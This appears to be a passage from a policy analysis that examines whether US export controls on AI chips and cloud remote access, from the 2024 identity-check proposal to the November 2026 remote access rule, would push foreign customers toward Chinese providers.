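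If the large clouds had obtained exemptions, most of their foreign customers would never have seen the new identity form. Forecasts of widespread departures therefore assume that the large clouds would not have obtained exemptions. The Commerce Department made the same assumption in its cost estimates, in which every affected company that acts on the rule builds an identity program.

A provider could have spent a great deal on an abuse program to qualify for an exemption and still had to build the identity checks. The draft set no deadline for the department's decision and let the department revoke an exemption at any time. It also listed suspicious identity documents among the warning signs that a provider should look for, and the coalition objected that a provider would have to collect identity documents to notice suspicious ones.

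Several groups suggested ways to fix these drafting problems. BSA wanted providers to qualify for an exemption by meeting existing standards, such as recognized cybersecurity certifications, without a formal application. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) asks for minimum requirements, time for providers to set up their programs in good faith, and a fair procedure before the department revokes an exemption. The institute was also studying whether providers could qualify as a consortium, which might have helped small hosts that could not afford a program alone.

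Without something like a consortium, the exemption would have favored the largest companies. A customer who objected to an identity check at a small host in Ohio might then have moved to Amazon or Microsoft, and no business would have left the country. The Ohio host would have had good reason to complain, but its loss would not have been evidence that customers were leaving for foreign providers.

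On this evidence, the large US clouds would probably have lost few existing business customers because of the checks. Those customers are slow to switch, and many would have faced little more than an extra form. The most likely losses were at small hosts, among new customers who wanted a cheap server the same day or did not want to say who they were. A badly designed rule, with a long wait before access and no workable exemption, could have driven away more customers, particularly companies choosing a cloud for the first time.

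### What became of the proposal

In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules before the end of the year, writing on the day the comment period closed. The department issued none in 2024, and the identity checks do not appear to have taken effect by December 2026. The AI reports and the duty to police foreign resellers lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The identity checks are based on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could still revive them, though after so long it might well want to ask for comments again.

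If the rule never took effect, no foreign customer has had to pass its checks, and the industry's 2024 predictions remain untested. US cloud sales have grown rapidly since then, but this does not disprove the predictions, because the checks that were supposed to drive customers away were not in place. For the same reason, the industry cannot cite a European ministry's move to a local cloud as confirmation.

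The threat of a rule alone might have put some customers off, as commenters had warned in 2021 about the special measures. A company choosing a cloud provider for the next ten years could reasonably have worried about what the US government would later require of it. But the trade groups named no customer who had left or stayed away for that reason, although the threat had been public for more than three years by April 2024.

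## Did the January 2025 compute limits threaten to hand customers to China?

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a year after it proposed identity checks and a week before it left office. The rule limited how much AI hardware most countries could buy. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes it as an effort to set the export and security terms for the world market in powerful AI.

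In 2024, trade groups had predicted that paperwork would annoy customers into leaving, but companies now predicted that customers would leave because Washington would not let US suppliers sell them enough. Customers who hit a limit would have an obvious reason to switch, so the argument depends mostly on how many would have hit one and whether anyone in China could have supplied them.

### Three tiers and four ways to buy

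The Bureau of Industry and Security put the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, in a top tier. Companies based there could buy any number of AI chips for use in those countries without a license, if they certified they would follow certain conditions. China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing near-total ban. The middle tier held every other country, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Israel, Poland and Portugal. A company's tier depended on its ownership as well as its location. SemiAnalysis gives the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

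A buyer in the middle tier needed no license for a small order, only a declaration that it was within its yearly limit. To sell more chips, the supplier could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would normally grant these licenses until the country had used up a fixed allocation for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. A government could increase its country's allocation, up to double, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

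Anyone planning something larger had to become a validated end user, a company that US agencies had vetted in advance. National status covered one company in one country. Universal status, open only to companies from the top tier, let them build almost anywhere with a single authorization.

One H100 scores about 15,831 TPP, so dividing by that number turns the limits into chips:

| Route | What the limit covers | Limit in TPP | H100-class chips |
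|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | One buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary license | A whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Ordinary license, with government assurances | A whole country, 2025–2027 | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
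| National validated end user | One company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | One company, worldwide | Percentages of its own total | Depends on the company |

A company with universal status could keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. An American company with that status also had to keep at least half in the United States. Small orders and validated companies' chips did not count against a country's allocation, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

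These were large numbers at the time. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich pointed out that the fastest US supercomputer, which models nuclear weapons, had 44,000 GPUs. Every middle-tier country could have built one of that size. A single cluster of 49,900 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The allocation alone would therefore not have stopped a country from training a model at the US government's threshold for concern. BIS relied on other provisions to prevent that, including a ban on validated companies training such models in middle-tier countries.

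CSIS warns that the caps would shrink as chips improved, because 49,900 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. This is a little misleading, since each GB300 counts for nearly four H100s and the total computing power would stay the same. But a country with a fixed allocation would still have fallen further behind the leading developers, who build larger clusters every year.

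### A 60,000-chip site in Malaysia

Suppose a US cloud company owns the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, none of them in Malaysia, and wants to add 60,000 there. Under universal status, it could keep at most 7 percent of its chips in Malaysia, which is 46,200 of the new total of 660,000. To open the whole site, it would need to own about 857,000 chips, so it would have to buy nearly 200,000 more for other countries. Otherwise, it could install about 45,000 in Malaysia and add the rest as its fleet grew elsewhere.

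An ordinary license would not make the plan possible. Malaysia's basic allocation is 10,000 chips smaller than the plan requires, and the 7 percent ceiling covers every AI chip the company puts in Malaysia, whichever type of authorization it uses.

The national route might work. Its limit reached about 80,000 H100s for each company in each country in the third quarter of 2025, and the percentage ceilings applied only to companies with universal status. SemiAnalysis reads the rule as letting top-tier companies use this route too. But the company would have to do without universal status and get a separate authorization for each middle-tier country where it wanted a big site. It would also have to give BIS a list of its customers and probably wait for Malaysia's government to reach an arrangement with the US government.

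If the company installed only 45,000 chips, the customers it could not serve could still choose something other than a Chinese cloud. A Malaysian bank screening payments for fraud could rent chips in Japan or Virginia, because BIS left customers free to run AI models remotely and to train models below the frontier. Lennart Heim of RAND, who had co-written the 2023 proposal for identity checks on large AI customers, told ChinaTalk that distance was not much of a problem for the largest models because they already take a while to compute an answer.

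The bank would have a harder time if its regulator required the data to stay in Malaysia, but it could then buy its own chips. The small-order exception would let it buy about $42 million worth each year without a license, at the roughly $25,000 per H100 implied by CSIS's estimates.

The exception was much less useful to a worldwide cloud company. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so all the company's sites that relied on the exception would have had to share 1,700 chips a year.

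### Oracle's three warnings

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS had published it, in posts by Ken Glueck, an executive vice president. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, responded to a draft in December by comparing the country quotas to US policy on telephone networks in Africa, a market he said the United States had handed to Huawei. He also argued that Chinese suppliers did not need to match Nvidia's chips. AI work runs on many chips at once, so a customer could make up for slower ones by buying more, a principle he named "Mario's Law" after the video game.

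Huawei's chips can substitute for Nvidia's up to a point. By CSIS's figures, a buyer would need about six to eight of Huawei's chips to match one of Nvidia's best, plus the electricity and network links to run them all. This substitution helps a foreign customer only if Huawei has a great many chips to spare.

On 5 January, Glueck (2025) made a bolder claim in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He wrote that the rule would shrink the global market available to American chip companies "by 80 percent" and give China what they lost. He showed no calculation. The sentence's only endnote links to a Wall Street Journal article. That link may not be a source for the 80 percent, because the same sentence also mentions the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes US chip factories.

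The 80 percent figure is hard to reconcile with where the chips were. Using data from SemiAnalysis, CSIS put more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity in top-tier countries. Leaving aside China, where the strongest chips were already off limits, even a complete ban on sales to the middle tier would at first have closed off less than a quarter of US companies' market. Counting countries does give a share close to 80 percent, since about 143 of some 185 were in the middle tier, but it gives Luxembourg the same weight as India, which buys more chips.

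*America Last?* (Glueck, 2025), published on 4 February, examined what Glueck called the "50/25/7 percent" rule in the final text. A company that put the full 7 percent of its computing power into each middle-tier country would reach the 25 percent ceiling after about three and a half countries (25 ÷ 7). Glueck concluded that most countries would get no chips from American companies with universal status. But 7 percent was a maximum, so the same company could have put 1 percent into each of 25 countries. The calculation also leaves out small orders, ordinary licenses and the national route.

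Glueck's complaint about security standards is stronger. Validated data centers had to meet requirements based on FedRAMP High, a US government standard for storing sensitive federal data. Glueck wrote that no data center abroad met the standard, partly because one of its controls requires a location under US jurisdiction. BIS asked for security "consistent with" the standard, which may have allowed foreign sites to qualify. But the upgrades would still have cost money, and customers would probably have paid for some of them.

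In the February post, Glueck also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just attracted worldwide attention, as evidence that customers had alternatives. Glueck wrote that customers who could not get American technology "will simply go elsewhere", to Chinese clouds running models like DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, as CSIS notes, and anyone can download R1 and run it on an American cloud. R1's popularity therefore does not show that Chinese clouds have the machines to serve customers abroad.

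Oracle had a lot to lose from the rule. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to take it over the 7 percent ceiling, and SemiAnalysis described the company as "way over" the limits. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was one of Oracle's top customers. Glueck may still be right, but his posts present the rule as a general danger when it hurt Oracle more than its larger rivals.

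### The chip makers and Microsoft

Nvidia condemned the rule the day BIS released it. It said the limits would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and complained that they covered technology already common in gaming computers. The rule was milder on this last point than Nvidia suggested, because it let companies ship chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers to the middle tier without a license.

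Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to the quantity limits in a post on 27 February 2025. He warned that customers in middle-tier countries would doubt whether they could rely on American supplies and would look elsewhere, and that China could gain ground as it had in 5G telephone networks. These doubts could lose American suppliers sales before a country came near its cap, so this version of the argument depends less on customers running out of chips, though it still depends on a Chinese supplier looking more reliable.

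The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) predicted in comments filed on 15 April that the rule would push foreign customers toward other suppliers "even if those alternatives are less advanced and secure". The association's members account for more than 99 percent of US chip revenue.

Its best argument is that a supplier who expects a country's allocation to run out has a reason to apply early and ask for too much, partly to shut out competitors. One large cloud company could take the whole allocation for around $1 billion by SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is not much for a company of that size. A country might therefore officially use up its allocation while many of its licensed chips went to a single provider. BIS tried to limit this by requiring a purchase order with each application and by making licenses expire after a year.

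The Semiconductor Industry Association cited two South China Morning Post articles to support its claim that customers would switch. One reports that Alibaba's cloud business was offering more AI models overseas. The other, published in May 2024, eight months before the rule, reports that Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt and released an Arabic language model. Both articles show that Chinese companies were looking for customers abroad, but not that they had enough AI chips to replace American ones. The association asked the government to base its controls on a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign suppliers could provide comparable goods in sufficient quantity, but did not offer one.

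### The government's case

BIS argued that any large stock of AI chips abroad carries some risk of theft or smuggling, even in an allied country. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It also accepted that foreign companies need many chips to get the full economic benefit of AI, and that American developers would have to build some of their clusters abroad.

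BIS tried to let chips spread while keeping the largest clusters in the top tier. It set the national route's limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A company in the middle tier could therefore have built large AI systems, but about a generation late.

The bureau expected "the vast majority of AI technology" to fall outside the controls, and the chip association called this simply incorrect. They were partly talking about different things. Most buyers would never have reached a cap, but suppliers would have had to certify, report or apply for a license for a much wider range of sales.

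BIS published no estimate of lost sales, and its long explanation of the rule does not discuss whether Chinese chip makers could make those sales instead. BIS did consider foreign competition in AI models, and left less powerful models uncontrolled because foreigners already had them. A similar analysis for chips would have tested the industry's main objection.

### Who would have run short?

RAND's researchers had looked for evidence that China could fill the gap. Goodrich told ChinaTalk that no one had found a single data center outside China with Chinese AI chips equivalent to 10,000 to 20,000 H100s. Chinese chip makers were struggling to supply even Baidu and Tencent at home. Heim had checked a database of notable AI systems and found that only two of the roughly 260 with known hardware were trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

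Glueck suspected that think tanks such as RAND had inspired the limits, so RAND's researchers may not be neutral. But one confirmed Chinese-equipped data center of that size would have refuted Goodrich's claim, and the rule's opponents had good reason to look for one. SemiAnalysis also rejected the idea that the rule would increase Huawei's influence abroad.

Goodrich thought that buyers who wanted to avoid the licensing process would turn to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the export thresholds for China. The AI Diffusion Rule did not limit the H20, so any middle-tier company could buy as many as it liked. The chip is poorly suited to training large models but good at running them. Many national AI projects wanted to run models, so the H20 was their easiest alternative to Nvidia's controlled chips.

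A few places would have faced a shortage. CSIS expected Malaysia to be hit hardest. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to advanced AI chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Malaysia's basic allocation would have needed only about 64 megawatts, and nearly all of the planned AI capacity would have depended on validated companies.

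India had plans for about 3,000 megawatts but relied more on the large American clouds, which could use the universal route. In Brazil, the developer Scala had proposed a single campus of 4,750 megawatts.

Malaysia's growth also shows why US officials were worried. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. If a cap had prevented a data center from serving ByteDance, the American supplier would have lost a customer the US government did not want it to have.

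### American clouds as the alternative

For many middle-tier customers, the rule would probably have made it harder to avoid an American cloud. A local company that wanted to build its own AI data center would have had to go through the national route, which involved a long application and government negotiations, while Microsoft or Amazon could have expanded under a single authorization. CSIS expected data center owners with loans to repay to lease their empty halls to the large foreign clouds instead of waiting for approval. Customers would then have built their systems around those clouds' software, making a later move to Huawei expensive.

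The Semiconductor Industry Association made much the same forecast when it warned that universal status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. This is hard to reconcile with its other warning, that customers would move to China. If American clouds took over a country's AI market, they would take business from local providers and smaller US companies, not lose it to China. Both outcomes could happen in different countries, but the association did not say where it expected each one.

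Even the large clouds did not share the advantage equally. SemiAnalysis thought Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would probably qualify for universal status, and that all the major American clouds were safely within the overall limits of 50 and 25 percent. But Microsoft was close to the 7 percent limit in Malaysia, so it could not have taken over the sites that Oracle might have had to abandon.

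Nvidia had different interests from its cloud customers. It sells to governments and local companies as well as to Microsoft, and ChinaTalk's guests disagreed about how much it would lose. Some of its chips would have gone to other countries instead, but Patel doubted that all of them could, because the West was already short of data centers with enough power.

### A slower kind of loss

Barath Harithas of CSIS agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, since it was one or two generations behind and had too few chips. He was more concerned about what middle-tier countries would do over many years. He expected them to use up their allocations first and then buy whatever else they could through validated companies. The richer ones might also invest in their own simpler chips for particular industrial tasks, or pool their computing power with neighbors. Even if these alternatives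 did not equal Nvidia, they would suffice if they were good enough and Washington could not cut them off.

Harithas called this a "Third Way" between the United States and China. A country could move away from US control without signing a contract with Huawei. China might still benefit, because countries with limited computing power would have reason to adopt efficient, freely available AI models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

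This claim is more plausible than Glueck's forecast but much harder to test, because it has no date and governments had other reasons to want their own chips. Harithas himself said that RISC-V, the most likely open chip design, was at an early stage for AI. He also thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the rule, which proved wrong within about three months.

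### Limits that barely applied

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and chips shipped from that day would have counted toward the caps. But companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

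As a result, no customer had to find another supplier because its country had used up its allocation. Oracle's prediction, like those of 2024, remains untested. The government's retreat shows that a new administration disliked the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule would have sent customers to China.

During the four months between the release and the retreat, middle-tier buyers could see the caps coming, and any who were ready to switch had a reason to start talking to Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments three months into this period and named no buyer who had done so, which counts slightly against the prediction. But large data center contracts take longer than three months to negotiate, and many buyers may have been waiting to see what President Trump would do.

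Others had reason to buy more American chips while they could. CNAS (2025), which supported the rule's security aims, warned in late April that even a short pause in the controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. High sales in early 2025 could therefore have reflected fear of the caps rather than indifference to them.

Goodrich suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, since executives have to be more careful in what they tell investors than in what they say when lobbying. He said some companies had previously called a new rule catastrophic and then told shareholders it would have no effect. As of January 2025, he had not seen any company warn its investors about the compute limits.

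The slower loss that Harithas described could continue without the rule. Middle-tier governments had learned that the US government was willing to ration their AI chips, and its decision not to enforce the limits did not guarantee that a later administration would not try again.

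## Does the argument hold when the customers being cut off are Chinese companies?

After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the worldwide compute limits in May 2025, US policy narrowed to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The newer rules are meant to stop Chinese AI laboratories from renting large clusters, so losing them as customers counts against a rule only if they find comparable machines elsewhere or if other customers leave too.

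### What Chinese companies did in 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement warning that suppliers might need a license to send advanced chips to some foreign data centers. The warning applied if the supplier knew that the data center would train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who helped with such training might also need a license. The policy did not affect most rentals to Chinese companies, because a data center that rented 10,000 chips to a Chinese chatbot company would rarely know of any military use.

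Many Chinese companies rushed to fill data centers in Singapore and Malaysia with Nvidia chips after the US dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Asia Times. Some bought the chips through overseas subsidiaries. Industry estimates suggest these subsidiaries may have received hundreds of thousands of restricted chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS said such purchases had always required a license, but Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* notes that the agency did not make data centers stop using the chips.

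Other Chinese companies legally rented from local operators. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that giant Malaysian data centers had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Renting abroad gave them access to chips that US export controls largely kept out of China. This effort suggests that they considered Chinese-made chips a poor substitute or could not get enough of them.

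In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access again, in a rule on selling chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory. The buyer must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, so a Chinese cloud company that bought H200s would have to know who was logging in to them.

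In 2024, American cloud providers complained that they would have to ask customers questions that foreign providers did not. Under the H200 condition, foreign providers must also identify their customers in exchange for American chips, so a customer who dislikes being identified gains little by moving to one. But the condition is hard to enforce because US officials have few ways to inspect a data center in Shenzhen.

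### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Its version would let BIS require licenses for remote access, but would not ban anything by itself. This power would settle the old question of whether the export rules can cover renting a chip.

The Senate's version, S. 3519, was still pending in early December 2026. On 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they expected the Act or something like it to advance, partly because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a powerful opponent of such restrictions, had just resigned. Huang had returned by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed the Act among legislation still on the way. The Senate has little time left, because bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3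 January 2027.

Oracle made a detailed case against the Act in June. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) argues that the country whose AI infrastructure spreads first will keep its lead, because customers rarely replace a system once they have built on it. Glueck's main example is Huawei's success in 5G networks. Glueck predicts that S. 3519 would lock American AI infrastructure out of "somewhere between 30 to 45 percent of the global market".

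Glueck gives no source or calculation for this range, just as he gave none for the 80 percent he predicted in January 2025. CSIS estimated that the United States and its 18 closest partners had more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity in early 2025. That leaves less than 25 percent for China, India, Southeast Asia and everywhere else, so even losing all of it would be a smaller loss than Glueck's lower figure. American companies also already could not sell their best chips in China.

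The 30 percent figure could be right only if the Act made American companies lose many customers in places like Germany and Japan. Glueck claims that it reaches allied countries and would prohibit service to any customer that "merely employs a Chinese national". If the Senate version works like the House version, that would happen only if BIS chose to use its new power that broadly. Glueck may also be counting all cloud services, because he objects that the bill does not mention AI chips or computing capacity. That is a reasonable complaint about the drafting, but it doesn't support a figure for the AI market.

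Glueck also says that the loss would make American dominance "mathematically impossible". His benchmark comes from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who said the United States would be winning if American technology made up 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years. A country shut out of 30 to 45 percent of a market can still hold 55 to 70 percent of it, which is a majority but misses Sacks's target. Sacks was also talking about American technology, which presumably includes Nvidia chips in a Malaysian company's data center, so an American cloud could lose business to that company without lowering the American share.

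Glueck's point about location is stronger. He writes that the Act would prohibit business with a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates but permit the same business with the same customer in Shenzhen or Ashburn, Virginia. The Shenzhen example is less troubling than it sounds, because American companies already need a license to put advanced chips there. But if the danger is what a Chinese company can train, it is odd to prohibit the business in Singapore while permitting it in Virginia.

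One possible defense of the difference is that US investigators can get into a data center in Virginia more easily than one abroad. In any case, the difference would give Chinese companies a reason to move their work to the United States, which is the opposite of what the customer-diversion argument predicts.

Oracle has a direct interest in the outcome. Dylan Patel named ByteDance as one of its top customers in 2025. Glueck accepts that the United States should keep its most advanced technology from China's military, intelligence services and smuggling networks. He disagrees with the Act's supporters about ordinary Chinese companies, the customers Oracle wants to keep.

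### What the November 2026 rule requires

The administration acted without waiting for the Senate, and its 2026 remote access rule took effect on 19 November. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

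Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule simply as a restriction on China, which is the only country on the list with large AI developers. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely reversing it.

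A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 200 of its newer GB300s. A cluster of 760 H100s draws roughly one megawatt. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, it would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. The threshold is therefore high enough for a Chinese airline or a university group but too low for a leading AI laboratory.

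An operator cannot always stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several sites. Suppose a Japanese company rents 500 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo to a Chinese laboratory. Each site is below the threshold of 12 million TPP, but together they come to about 14.2 million. Morrison Foerster explains that the sites count as one if they are "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the two sites run separately, the operator stays under the limit. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to matter a great deal to industry, and suggests that companies comment on both before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

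The license requirement also covers changes of use. If the Japanese company bought its chips for local customers and later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, it then needs a license. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the rule applies however small the server's share of American content is.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which may leave them unable to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule includes "contestable" claims by BIS about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. That could make some operators nervous about applying, since they would have to describe what they had been doing.

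BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. The exemption should spare much ordinary Chinese business abroad, but it may be hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can also train language models. The exemption and the threshold make the rule much narrower than the Act that Glueck described.

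### Five countries, and an exception for American companies

Another part of the rule applies regardless of who the customers are. Suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of chip smuggling. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

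Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this five-country requirement, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. They are not exempt from the rule on serving Chinese companies. The two parts combine like this:

| Data center | Customer | Does the supplier need a license for new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor | Malaysian bank | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
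| US-owned, in Johor | Malaysian bank | No, if it reports the shipment |
| US-owned, in Johor | Chinese laboratory using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because the customer is over the threshold |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka | Chinese laboratory using 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka | Chinese laboratory using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because the customer is over the threshold |
| US-owned, in Virginia | Chinese laboratory using 2,000 H100s | No, because the chips stay in the United States |

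For the Malaysian bank, the rule makes an American cloud the easier choice. A local operator has to apply for a license and wait, while Amazon or Microsoft can expand nearby without one. European and Japanese clouds are at the same disadvantage. OVHcloud would need a license to put advanced chips in Singapore, but Oracle would not.

SemiAnalysis had predicted much the same effect from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it expected to shift chips toward the big American clouds operating overseas or send demand back to the United States. The 2026 rule goes further in one respect, because its exemption has none of the percentage limits that the AI Diffusion Rule placed on what American companies could build abroad.

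So for lawful customers in these five countries, the burden falls mainly on the alternatives to American clouds, which is the opposite of the customer-diversion argument's first premise. It might still hold for customers who insist on a locally owned provider. An Indonesian ministry that will not use an American cloud can either wait for a local operator to get its license or choose an operator with Huawei chips. Tan had already reported a worry that vetting costs would push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, and the license requirement adds to those costs.

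Governments may also remember that the United States has restricted their chip supply twice in two years. Malaysia and Brazil were in the middle tier in January 2025, left it in May when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, and needed licenses again 18 months later. This somewhat supports Barath Harithas's view that such countries will slowly look for suppliers Washington cannot cut off. The exemption might speed this up, because it favors American companies over those countries' own companies.

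### The first two weeks

Sellers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues relay a report from the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the makers of its AI servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in those countries that they cannot deliver even existing orders, and banks have frozen lending to related projects. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report of 25 November that deals worth billions of dollars have stalled.

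SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published both articles by Patel and Nanos, has a more exact total. It tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business "delayed or cancelled" since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary published on 5 December. The summary does not give separate figures for delayed and cancelled business, or for the share that belonged to American clouds.

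The stopped shipments and frozen loans are delays so far, and could end with a license, a new tenant or a cancelled project. An operator that sells its chips has probably given up on its Chinese tenant, but someone else will use the chips. Neither shows a customer switching providers, which is what the argument predicts, and none of these reports names a customer that has moved to a Chinese cloud.

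Much of the $12.58 billion may also have belonged to Malaysian and Singaporean operators. If ByteDance gives up a lease with a local company in Johor, Nvidia may lose future chip sales, but no American cloud provider loses a customer. The total equals about 7.5 percent of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That comparison probably exaggerates the total's importance, because large AI contracts usually run for several years.

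These are also very early figures. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies can continue until 17 February, so mostly new servers and unfinished projects have been affected so far. The losses could grow considerably in the spring if BIS refuses most license applications. If it approves many, some of the delayed business may come back.

Other customers might take the abandoned capacity. Parekh suggested on 30 November that the restrictions could free chips and data center space for American laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI. But he also said that a lot of other computing power was coming up for rent at the same time, with SpaceX cutting its prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent. If supply is loosening, operators will find it harder to replace a Chinese tenant than they would in the tight market implied by Amazon's claim that it has sold most of its 2027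 capacity.

In Washington, the rule's supporters judge it by how much computing power it denies to Chinese developers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step that would help protect America's lead in AI. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November. American companies could lose business in China through retaliation whether or not any cloud customer switches provider, and Glueck's argument does not depend on retaliation.

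### Where a Chinese laboratory could go

A Chinese laboratory that loses its cluster in Malaysia has several options, some of which would keep it with American companies. It could apply for a license through its current data center, or rent or build in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. This is Glueck's Ashburn example, and it is probably the largest gap in the rule. Supporters of the restrictions have good reason to close it, and a law giving BIS clear power over remote access might let them.

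The laboratory could also spread its work over many unconnected sites, each below the threshold. Ten sites with 750 H100s each could run a finished model for users, because each site can hold its own copy. They would be close to useless for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results during training. This is consistent with AIAIAI.FYI's report that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models overseas.

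Chinese companies need chips in China to train models there. Some could be H200s bought under the January rule, and others could be smuggled. Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip in an H100 server, that would be up to 1.2 million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips that use more power.

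The estimate comes from the firm's own model of chip production, but Nanos and colleagues offer some public evidence of smuggling. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so the gap suggests that most of these servers travel through other countries. Many of them are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. The trade figures make large-scale smuggling plausible, but they don't confirm the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

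A laboratory that turns to smuggled chips is still using American technology, but no American cloud earns money from it or can switch it off. This is part of Patel and colleagues' case for letting Chinese laboratories rent chips outside China. They argue that the old arrangement brought profits to American companies and let the United States monitor the laboratories and cut them off almost instantly. They also think it slightly reduced China's motivation to use its own chips. They say they would prefer limits like those of the AI Diffusion Rule, and SemiAnalysis does not oppose export controls in general.

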